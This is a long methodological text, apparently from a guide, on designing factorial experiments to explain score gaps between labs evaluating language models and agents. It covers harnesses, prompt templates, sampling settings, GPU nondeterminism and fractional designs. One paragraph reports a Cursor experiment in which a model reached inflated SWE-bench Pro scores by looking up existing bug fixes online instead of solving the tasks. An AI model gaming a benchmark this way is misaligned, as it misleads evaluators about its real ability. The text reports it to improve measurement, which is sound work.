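The harness does more when a benchmark tests agents, and the score gaps between harnesses grow. HAL's developers compared harnesses written for a particular benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software issues. In individual HAL results on SWE-bench Verified Mini cited by Zhang and colleagues, moving to the general-purpose harness lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so there is no interaction between model and harness for this pair. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so the effect isn't the same for every model.

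**Tools.** On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, Kapoor and colleagues tried one harness that drives the browser through automation software and another that analyses screenshots. Claude models did better with the first and OpenAI's models with the second. Zhang and colleagues list a case in which adding a search tool raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by about 2 points, and another in which an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after the company Vercel cut the agent's tools from 15 to 2. Broken tools can also affect scores. On three of HAL's benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed.

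**Context handling.** The harness determines which parts of the model's earlier work stay in its context. This was the main known difference between the two harnesses that gave GPT-6 Astra such different scores on ARC-AGI-3. The interface the harness uses to send requests can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one, and OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

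**Step and time limits.** A limit on steps or tokens means the same thing on any machine. A time limit doesn't, because a slow server gets less done before time runs out. In Epoch AI's tests, a few responses hit the default limit of 10 minutes. If two laboratories use the same time limit on different hardware, they have in effect given the model different budgets, and the experimenter should replace the time limit with a token limit or record how often it ends a run. (Memory limits on the agent's computing environment raise a similar problem and belong with the hardware.)

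A harness may handle retries by resending a failed request, which repairs a technical fault, or by showing the agent an error and letting it try again, which changes the task. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that fixed a mistake partway through a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This doesn't prove that a more generous retry rule would raise scores, because easy tasks may also produce errors that are easy to fix. Running the same tasks with the rule on and off would show whether it does.

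**Access to the internet and version history.** Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so an agent may be able to find the fix instead of working it out. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports an experiment at the coding-software company Cursor. The strict version of the harness removed the project's history and blocked nearly all internet access. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 changed by less than 1 point. The experiment applied both restrictions together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. An automated review of Opus 4.8's runs suggests that the web mattered more, since the model found the fix online in 57% of them and searched the project's history in 9%.

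### The prompt template

The template is a bundle too. Habba, Arviv and colleagues, in *DOVE*, divide it into five parts and cross them:

| Part | Examples of levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 13 paraphrases | 13 |
| Separators between options | semicolons, vertical bars | 7 |
| Labels of options | capital letters, Roman numerals | 6 |
| Order of options | original order, correct answer first | 6 |
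| Worked examples | none, five | 2 |

This gives 13 × 7 × 6 × 6 × 2 = 6,552 versions of each question. DOVE is a public dataset of about 250 million model answers to such versions of 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets.

Habba and colleagues isolate the effect of each part of the prompt template by averaging over all the other parts, as for a main effect. For Mistral 7B, the best and worst wordings differed by 8 points. The labels interacted with the model, since OLMoE did best with Greek letters, which were only third best for Mistral. Worked examples made models less sensitive to the rest of the template, though scores on some datasets still varied by more than 20 points.

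In DOVE's most extreme result, one model's accuracy on the dataset HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the template. One of the answer orderings always puts the correct answer first, and a model that favours the first option would score close to 100% there without knowing anything. No ordinary evaluation orders answers this way, so the range probably reflects the model's bias towards certain positions more than how far two laboratories' scores could differ.

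The models in DOVE are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Sclar and colleagues had already found in 2023 that subtle changes to a template could move the accuracy of open models by as much as 76 points on some tasks, according to *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* by Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues. Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. The best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points within a single subject, but the differences were fairly small when averaged over all 57 subjects. A template that helps in one subject may hurt in another, so much of the effect cancels out. No template was consistently best across models.

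Epoch AI thinks the prompt usually has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks but can have a large effect in agentic tasks. The evidence above mostly fits this view. It would be a mistake to leave the template out of the experiment, or to assume that it changes scores by tens of points because it did so for small models in 2023.

DOVE doesn't vary the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the conversation. Of the four packages that Epoch AI compared on GPQA-Diamond, two send no system prompt and one sends "You are a helpful assistant." The fourth, OpenAI's simple-evals, chooses the prompt by model. It sends that same sentence to some older GPT models, a long prompt to two Claude models, and none to reasoning models. Two laboratories could use this package with different model labels and send different prompts without noticing.

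The harness may also add instructions that conflict with the benchmark's. The instructions for AssistantBench, a test of web research, are to return an empty answer if the agent can't find the information. Kapoor and colleagues found a harness whose instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the benchmark scored as wrong, though neither instruction alone would have caused this.

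### Choosing the levels

Lab A and Lab B should use the exact text of their two templates as levels, down to the line breaks. If the templates differ in several details, the laboratories can treat the template as one factor and measure the effect of the whole template. They need to split it into a separate factor for each detail only if that effect is large and they want to know which detail caused it. Splitting it from the start would take far more runs.

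An experiment on evaluation practice in general can't take its levels from two particular laboratories, so it needs a rule for choosing them. Li and colleagues required a documented source for each value, such as a benchmark's paper, a package's default or related research. They fixed the rules before seeing the results and marked two levels, a step-by-step template and a temperature of 0.7, as less established. On XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared in the full grid, and five still appeared without the marked levels. Readers who think those levels unrealistic can see how much the rankings depend on them. The rule still leaves room for judgment, since Li and colleagues say they chose both of their nonzero temperatures themselves and that neither is a published default.

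The levels of a factor should also measure the same ability. Habba and colleagues use only prompts that preserve the intent of the question, so that an ideal model would do equally well on all of them. On benchmarks built from old bugs, internet access changes what is measured, because the score then mixes the ability to fix a bug with the ability to find someone else's fix. Comparing likelihood scoring with written answers raises the same problem. Jain recommends deciding which behaviour to measure and designing the harness around it.

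If two laboratories differed in such a setting, it still belongs in their experiment, since it may explain the whole gap between their scores. But a large effect would mean that they had given the model different tests, so the effect should not go into an estimate of how much scores vary across equivalent setups.

### Impossible combinations and nested factors

Some combinations of levels can't exist. Likelihood scoring compares fixed answers and draws no tokens at random, so it has no temperature to vary. In the grid by Li and colleagues, this leaves four of six combinations:

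| | No random sampling | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | possible | possible | possible |
| Likelihood | possible | impossible | impossible |

Crossing the six combinations of scoring method and temperature with four templates and three numbers of worked examples would give 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 configurations, but only 48 can run because two of the six combinations are impossible. Experimenters should mark the impossible configurations before choosing a design, because the usual formulas apply only when every combination of levels is possible. The safest comparison of scoring methods uses only the runs without random sampling, where both methods are available. Averaging over all the written-answer runs would mix the effect of scoring method with that of temperature. Alternatively, experimenters can merge scoring method and temperature into one factor with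 four levels, one for each possible combination.

Combinations that are odd but possible can be worth testing. A strict extraction rule makes little sense with a template that doesn't ask for the required format, but Lab B used this pair. Without it, the experiment could not detect the interaction that explains much of the gap.

A factor is nested in another when its levels exist, or keep their meaning, only within one level of the other. For example, a rule for compressing the context exists only in a harness that compresses it. If only one laboratory's harness retries failed calls, the delay between retries is nested in the retry setting. An experiment can measure a nested factor's effect only where the factor exists, so the effect has no average over the levels of the factor above it. When the aim is to explain a gap between two laboratories, the simplest solution is to keep the nested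 setting at the value its laboratory used and treat it as part of the level. The retry factor then has two levels, "no retries" and "three retries, ten seconds apart."

Missing runs cause a similar problem even where the combinations are possible. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed HAL data covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. Most benchmarks had a harness that no other benchmark used, so part of the difference between harnesses could not be separated from the difference between benchmarks. On USACO, a set of programming problems, the data include 13 models and 2 harnesses but only 14 of the 26 possible pairs, so only one model can have run with both harnesses. Statistical software will still estimate an interaction between model and harness from such data, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions of the analysis.

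### One standard harness or several

If harnesses have such large effects, evaluators could agree on one and stop varying it. The best reason to do so is that people usually want to compare models, and a comparison is hard to interpret when each model has its own harness. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had tested four or more of their models with the same harness on only two of their nine benchmarks. Epoch AI adds that customising the harness for each model risks tuning the harness to the benchmark. The maintainers of SWE-bench therefore run every model with mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model only a command line, and their website now shows these results by default for SWE-bench Verified.

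A simple harness needn't hold strong models back. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists scores of 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% for the top three models in September, all using the simple harness mini-SWE-agent. A better harness could add at most 3 points to the highest score.

The best reason to vary the harness is that a standard one isn't neutral, and CORE-Bench Hard is the clearest example. HAL first scored Claude Opus 4.5 with its standard harness, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then reported much better results with Claude Code. HAL's developers checked his results, corrected some grading errors and declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Anyone relying on the standard harness would have thought the model failed more than half of the tasks.

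Hardy and colleagues put this argument in statistical terms. They estimate the reliability of a ranking, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. For fixed pairs of model and harness, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 across HAL's nine benchmarks. For the models themselves, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. More tasks hardly help, because even with unlimited tasks the reliability of a model ranking can't exceed

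$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from models suiting some harnesses better than others, and $n_a$ is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, one harness gives at most 0.5 and four give at most 0.8. The estimates for individual benchmarks are imprecise, since each had only two or three harnesses, but the formula doesn't depend on them.

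The two sides are mostly asking different questions. Testing models in one standard harness shows which does better in that harness, and testing them in several shows whether the result holds in others. Zhang and colleagues, who argue strongly that harnesses matter, accept both approaches as long as evaluators disclose what they used. Epoch AI suggests using a standard harness to compare models and the leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do.

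Lab A and Lab B have to vary the harness for now, because a setting they hold fixed can't explain the gap between their scores. Afterwards they may well agree on a standard harness. They could test it from time to time with the smallest experiment that Zhang and colleagues recommend, which crosses two models with two harnesses. If one model's lead over the other differs between the harnesses by more than the noise, the standard harness favours one of the models.

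## Making factors of the sampling settings and the hardware

Lab A and Lab B still have three factors to define: the temperature, the output token limit, and the GPU with its numerical precision. These settings can change how much a score varies between runs as well as its average, and the effects of some depend on how others are set. This complicates the design, even though most of the settings are single numbers and look easier to vary than an extraction rule.

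### Temperature and top-p

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The sampling software turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches 0, the leading token's probability approaches 100%. Software therefore treats a temperature of exactly 0 as an instruction to take the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

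Top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, a top-p of 0.95 removes the third token at temperature 0.5 but keeps it at temperature 1. This dependence on temperature can be large. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with top-p nearly collapsed at temperature 2, while a different rule for removing unlikely tokens preserved most of it. Few evaluators use a temperature of 2, so an experiment that included it would mostly measure a problem that rarely arises in their work.

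Top-p has no effect at temperature 0, because the model always picks the most likely token and top-p never excludes that token. If an experiment crosses temperatures of 0 and 0.7 with two values of top-p, and top-p changes the score by 4 points at 0.7, its main effect is the average of 4 and 0. That average, 2 points, is wrong at both temperatures. It is better to treat top-p as nested within the nonzero temperature and report the 4-point effect.

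A higher temperature can raise or lower the average score. On a benchmark of 300 items with one-token answers, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a single wrong answer 40% for every item would score 100% at temperature 0 and about 60% at temperature 1. If the probabilities were reversed, it would score 0% and about 40%. In both cases the standard deviation between runs would rise from zero to $\sqrt{300\times0.6\times0.4}/300$, or 2.8 percentage points.

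With long answers, taking the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely answer, and it can trap a model in a loop. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits per parameter. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The share of answers with loops fell from 28.8% to 18.0%, and the share that reached the token limit fell from 26.2% to 13.2%. Part of the effect of temperature may therefore depend on the token limit.

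In the runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 added 11.0 and 15.2 points to DeepSWE-preview's scores with the two harnesses. Devstral-2's scores hardly changed, but its temperature rose only from 0 to 0.2, so the comparison doesn't show that it is less sensitive to temperature.

The spread behaves less like the one-token example. It was not smaller at temperature 0 in any of the six comparisons by Bjarnason and colleagues. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran several reasoning strategies at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. The spread of scores at 0 was comparable to that at 0.7, and in several cases wider. A laboratory therefore can't assume that setting the temperature to 0 makes repeat runs unnecessary.

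### Seed, reasoning effort and token limit

The seed is the number that starts the pseudo-random sequence used to draw tokens. It makes a poor factor because its values are arbitrary, so an "effect of seed 8" would not help explain a gap between the laboratories. Changing the seed gives another repeat run. Using the same seed at both laboratories doesn't guarantee the same draws. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that differences in the order of computation can alter the random sequence even when the seed is fixed.

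The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Potatmitis and colleagues varied it on three models, with ten runs at each setting. The number of output tokens rose with every step up in effort, but the differences in score were too small to distinguish from variation between runs. Effort could still matter, since a small effect may need more than ten runs to detect and other models or tasks may respond more strongly. Effort can also interact with the token limit. If the limit is tight, a model on high effort may run out of tokens before it answers, which would lower its score.

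The token limit tends to act as a threshold. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026), GPT-5 needed a minimum number of tokens to solve a task about short programs, while the smaller gpt-5-mini didn't improve with a higher limit. The effect of changing the limit can therefore depend on the model.

The effect of a token limit can also depend on the prompt template. *AI4Fire* (2026), a benchmark of wildfire tasks, set a limit of 1,536 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the limit on 61 tool-use questions and never wrote the required answer line, and a fallback extraction rule scored only 3 of the 61 as correct. The model also came close to the limit on 44 resource-allocation questions, but it had already given its answer on those. A template that asks for the answer first protects the score from a low limit, though it may leave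 the model less room to reason before answering.

Counting the answers that hit the token limit takes little work and bounds the limit's effect on the score. If 6 of Lab B's 300 answers hit it, a higher limit could correct at most those 6, which would add 2 points. The bound fails if the harness gives the model its token limit, because changing the limit may then change every answer.

Some providers fix or ignore a setting, so it can't serve as a factor. *AI4Fire* notes that the service for GPT-6 Astra fixes the temperature at 1. According to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), the company's reasoning model accepts a temperature but doesn't use it.

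### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports asking the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

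The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, so a total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

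Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores only 7 binary digits of a number's fractional part, compared with 10 for FP16, another 16-bit format, and 23 for the 32-bit format FP32. Both 16-bit formats round 1.00012 to 1.

A model computes its logits from very long sums, which the GPU may divide into parts and then combine. Several things determine the order:

- The GPU type matters because software libraries choose different low-level routines, called kernels, for different chips. The chips' matrix units also round differently.
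- The number of GPUs matters because dividing a model among more of them divides the sums differently.
- The batch size, meaning the number of requests processed together, matters because a small batch may leave parts of the GPU idle unless the kernel divides each sum more finely.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads, whose results are added in the order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the usual cause is instead the batch size, which depends on the server's load and so can change between identical requests. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results, and the ordinary computation of a language model doesn't depend on which thread finishes first. After the company replaced the kernels with ones that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were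 identical.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that results were identical to the last bit when the model, inputs, GPU type, software, number format and division among GPUs were all the same. Changing the batch size could alter a request's result even when its input stayed the same.

A rounding difference changes the answer only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how common such near-ties are. At about 1% of positions, the gap between the two highest logits was below 0.1, so the leading token was at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up. Switching between GPU types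 in BF16 typically changed the gap by 0.063.

These figures are enough for a rough estimate of how often answers split. For small gaps, the chance that a gap is below $x$ is roughly $0.1x$, so about 0.6% of positions have a gap below 0.063. Only a shift towards the runner-up can change the token, which halves the chance to about 0.3% per token. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one change is

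$$1-0.997^{1000}\approx 95\%$$

Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, and every later token may change too. Bjarnason and colleagues found that for DeepSWE-preview with their minimal harness, the median first difference between two runs came at token 5 with temperature 1.0 and at token 56 with temperature 0. Agents write thousands of tokens, so delaying the first difference by 51 tokens does little to keep two runs the same.

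### How much the accuracy changes

Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects scores. They crossed two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They ran each of the 12 resulting configurations in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 configurations, in percentage points, under greedy decoding. The first two models reason at length before answering. AIME'24 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 has 500 easier ones.

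| Benchmark and precision | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, BF16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME'24, FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME'24, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, BF16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH500, FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH500, FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

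The 9.15 points is a standard deviation, so the best and worst configurations must have differed by more than that. But it is also large in large part because the benchmark is small. On 30 problems, 9.15 points is less than three problems. If every problem were a coin toss in every configuration, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

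Answer lengths varied too. For both reasoning models, the standard deviation for a typical AIME'24 problem in BF16 was more than 9,000 tokens, compared with about 120 to 210 for the other two models. Hardware can therefore affect which answers reach a token limit, even if both laboratories set the same limit.

For a factorial experiment, the most important question is whether some hardware consistently gives higher scores or whether changing the hardware only reshuffles which items the model gets right. In a second experiment that helps to answer this, Yuan and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 0.7 and compared average accuracy across six combinations of batch size and GPU count. With 16 runs per combination on AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviations of these averages were 1.7 and 1.5 points for the two reasoning models. With 64 runs, they fell to 0.4 and 0.9. Chance variation halves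 when the number of runs quadruples, whereas a lasting effect of the hardware would remain. The results therefore look much more like reshuffling than a consistent advantage for some hardware.

Yuan and colleagues attribute this spread mainly to limited precision. Limited precision may trigger the differences, but their size is close to that of ordinary sampling noise. If $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single attempt, averaged 0.1 over the problems, sampling alone would give standard deviations of 1.4 points with 16 runs and 0.7 with 64. With 64 runs, the overall spread was no smaller with FP32 (0.7 points) than with BF16 (0.5 points).

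### What the 2026 studies add

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at token probabilities instead of finished answers. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other randomly chosen prompts, on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. The probabilities varied by similar amounts on all four chips and for all the models, including versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

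This pattern follows from the formula that turns logits into probabilities. With two tokens, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their logits changes the first token's probability by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. A change of 0.063 moves a probability of 50% by 1.6 points but a probability of 99% by only 0.06 points. Two models with equally noisy logits may therefore differ in how much their answers vary, because one more often gives its top tokens similar probabilities or writes longer answers.

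Fu and colleagues argue that these shifts also matter at temperatures above 0. The shifts change the text, but their effect on an average score is probably small unless they consistently favour right or wrong answers. A token with a probability of 50% is already chosen only half the time, so raising that probability to 51.6% adds little to the uncertainty.

Two studies found opposite effects of batch size, but they measured different kinds of variation. Fu and colleagues changed the other prompts in the batch and found more variation with larger batches, across sizes of 2 to 16 requests on one GPU. Yuan and colleagues compared hardware setups and found more variation with smaller batches, across sizes of 8 to 32 on two or four GPUs. Experimenters should record the batch size rather than rely on either trend to correct for it.

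Cooper and colleagues extended the comparison to the newer H100, testing three models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding. In BF16, 31% to 100% of a benchmark's problems got different answer texts on at least one pair of GPU types. Even on a single GPU, up to 25% of comparisons between seeds showed different texts, although greedy decoding doesn't use the seed. These percentages are for changes in the text, which often leave the final answer the same.

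A laboratory that runs the model itself can avoid nearly all of these differences. LayerCast, a method by Yuan and colleagues, stores the parameters in 16 bits but computes in 32. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, it reduced the share of differing problems to at most 0.51%. Cooper and colleagues' own method, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of addition in the model's largest computations. It left no differences in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark and one differing problem in the twelfth, and it ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

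### A change of date that looked like a change of GPU

Cooper and colleagues also traced some differences between GPUs to the date in the prompt rather than to the hardware. The template that formats conversations for Llama 3.2 normally inserts the date into the system prompt. When a series of runs continued past midnight, later runs therefore got a different prompt from earlier ones, even though every setting in the configuration was the same. This produced differences between GPUs of up to 37.60% where there would otherwise have been none.

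The artefact also appeared between seeds on the same GPU, and it affected both ReproFuse and the ordinary setup. GPU type would not explain either pattern. The other two models' templates contain no date. Cooper and colleagues fixed the date in all the runs they reported.

Suppose Lab A tests its own GPUs on Monday and borrows Lab B's on Tuesday. Any other difference between the two days that affects scores would then look like an effect of the GPU. For example, the software may insert the current date when it fills in the prompt template, which comparing the complete inputs would reveal. Running the configurations in random order helps with differences that nobody has thought to look for.

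Batch size can cause the same confusion. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) compared A100 and H100 GPUs using diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. In one comparison, the recorded batch size was 1 in some runs and 32 in others, so the paper warns that the difference can't be attributed to the GPU type alone.

### The machine on which an agent works

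The computer on which an agent runs commands, installs software and tests its work can affect its score even if the model's GPUs stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents.

The experiment began when Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were also failing because of infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Terminal-Bench recommends amounts of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic's system treated these amounts as both a guaranteed minimum and a hard maximum, so it stopped any task whose memory use exceeded the limit, even briefly. The leaderboard's system used the same recommended amounts but let tasks exceed them temporarily.

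Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource configurations, from strict enforcement (1x) to no upper limit, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points in total. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

The score rose partly because fewer tasks crashed and partly because more memory let the agent use approaches that a tighter limit ruled out. Between 1x and three times the specified resources (3x), errors fell by 3.7 points, to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than noise, because most of the tasks that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if the agent solved every task that no longer crashed, more than 2 of those points must have come from tasks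 that had not crashed at 3x.

A task that requires fitting a statistical model shows most clearly how resource limits change what the benchmark measures. Some AI models start by installing a large set of Python packages, which works under generous limits but runs out of memory under tight ones. Others write the mathematics using only the standard library. Tight limits favour the second approach, so the resource limit can interact with the choice of AI model. Anthropic found that the effect had the same direction for its other models but varied in size.

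The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. The score was only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. A resource effect measured on one benchmark therefore can't simply be subtracted from scores on another.

Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed amount of computing resources and the hard maximum separately, and setting them so that scores at the two differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a maximum of 3x met this condition and removed almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors. But if two laboratories have already published different scores, an experiment to explain the difference should use the limits and enforcement methods they had at the time, including any that caused crashes.

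### Choosing levels and deciding what is noise

Suppose Lab A and Lab B run an open model on their own GPUs and find these settings in their records:

| Setting | Lab A | Lab B | Role in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 | 0 | Factor C |
| Output token limit | 32,000 | 8,000 | Factor D |
| GPU and precision | H100, BF16 | A100, FP16 | Factor E |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 0.95 | Held fixed |
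| Reasoning effort | Medium | Medium | Held fixed |
| Seed | Not fixed | Not fixed | New seed for each repeat run |
| Server load | Varies | Varies | Part of the noise |

To explain the difference between their own scores, the laboratories need to test only the two values they used. An experiment on evaluation practice in general could test temperatures of 0, the developer's recommended value and 1, because two levels can't reveal a score that peaks between them. Token limits are better spaced by doubling, such as 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000, because their effect may appear suddenly at some threshold. For an agent's memory, the Anthropic results suggest including the specified amount, three times that amount, and no limit.

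Hardware should be a factor when the laboratories consistently use different hardware, can reproduce both versions, and have reason to think the difference could change the average score. The effect of numerical precision depends on the levels compared. BF16 and FP16 may differ by little more than noise, but compression to 2 bits can severely degrade a model. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scored only 16–17% at 2 bits, whatever the temperature.

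Server load should be treated as noise, because it changes from run to run and nobody sets it. The repeat runs therefore have to cover its normal range. Ten runs on one night of light load would make the noise look smaller than it is. Anthropic has noticed, though not formally measured, that agents' pass rates vary with the time of day, and suggests running evaluations at several times and on several days.

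Lab A can test whether the GPUs matter before committing to a full experiment. When it reran its own setup, 24 of 300 items changed between right and wrong. If it ran the same setup on Lab B's hardware and again about 24 items changed, with similar numbers of gains and losses, the hardware would look like another source of noise. If instead 36 items changed, 26 for the worse and 10 for the better, the net loss of 16 would be 2.7 times its standard error of about $\sqrt{36}=6$. That would be good evidence that the hardware, or something that changed along with it, lowers the score.

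The laboratories could also remove the numerical noise by using greedy decoding with fixed-order kernels. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for a single greedy run, and several sampled runs when computing power allows. Sampled runs suit a factorial experiment better. A deterministic setup gives the same score every time, but changing one word of the template can still change the text of many answers, and some will become right or wrong by luck. Repeated sampling at a nonzero temperature can measure the size of that luck, which rerunning the deterministic setup can't. Lab B used a temperature of 0, however, so the experiment has to include that level too. At that level, the laboratories should keep the ordinary kernels and let the server load vary as it did when Lab B produced its score.

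## Choosing which combinations of settings to run

Running all 32 of Lab A and Lab B's configurations is called a full factorial design, and it lets an experimenter estimate every main effect and every interaction separately. However, the number of configurations grows quickly as factors are added. Six two-level factors need 64 configurations and ten need 1,024, which takes 307,200 model answers to run once with 300 items. Adding levels also increases the number of configurations, and five factors with three levels each need 243.

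Running every combination of five settings, each with two versions, gives 32 scores. From these an experimenter can calculate 31 effects: 5 main effects, 10 interactions between two settings, and 16 interactions among three or more. Many of these effects are usually of little interest. Box and Hunter expect interactions among three or more settings to be negligible in many experiments, because responses tend to vary smoothly and the versions of a setting tend to behave in similar ways.

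In a fractional factorial design, the experimenter runs only some of the configurations, chosen so that the effects of interest get mixed up only with effects that are probably small. It is less clear that this is safe for benchmarks, because a strict extraction rule or a tight token limit can act as a threshold.

### Building a fraction by hand

In the design table, −1 stands for Lab A's level of a factor and +1 for Lab B's. The first three columns list all eight combinations of extraction (A), template (B) and temperature (C), with A changing fastest. The columns for the token limit (D) and the hardware (E) are products of those columns, D = AB and E = AC. In the first run, for example, A and B are both −1, so D is +1 and the run uses Lab B's token limit.

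To see what such a design gets right and wrong, suppose the true scores follow this formula:

$$y = 67.5 - 2A - B - 0.5C - AB$$

D and E don't appear because they have no effect. The formula gives 70 for Lab A's configuration and 63 for Lab B's, and it reproduces the earlier table for extraction and template. Switching a factor from −1 to +1 changes its term by twice the coefficient, so the true main effects are −4 for extraction, −2 for the template and −1 for temperature, and the interaction AB is −2. The laboratories wouldn't know any of this. They would see only the eight scores, which here contain no noise:

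| Run | A | B | C | D = AB | E = AC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | 70 |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | 68 |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | 70 |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | 64 |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | 69 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | 67 |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | 69 |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | 63 |

Each main effect is estimated as the average of the four scores at + minus the average of the four at −. For extraction, this gives 65.5 − 69.5 = −4 points, which is correct. The estimates for the template (−2), temperature (−1) and hardware (0) are also correct. But the token limit has no effect, and its estimate is 66.5 − 68.5 = −2 points.

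### Aliases

The mistake happens because the fraction was built by making D's column the product of A's and B's. The same sum therefore estimates both the effect of the token limit and the interaction between extraction and template. The two effects are aliases, meaning that nobody can separate them using these eight scores. More items or repeat runs would reduce the noise but wouldn't remove the alias.

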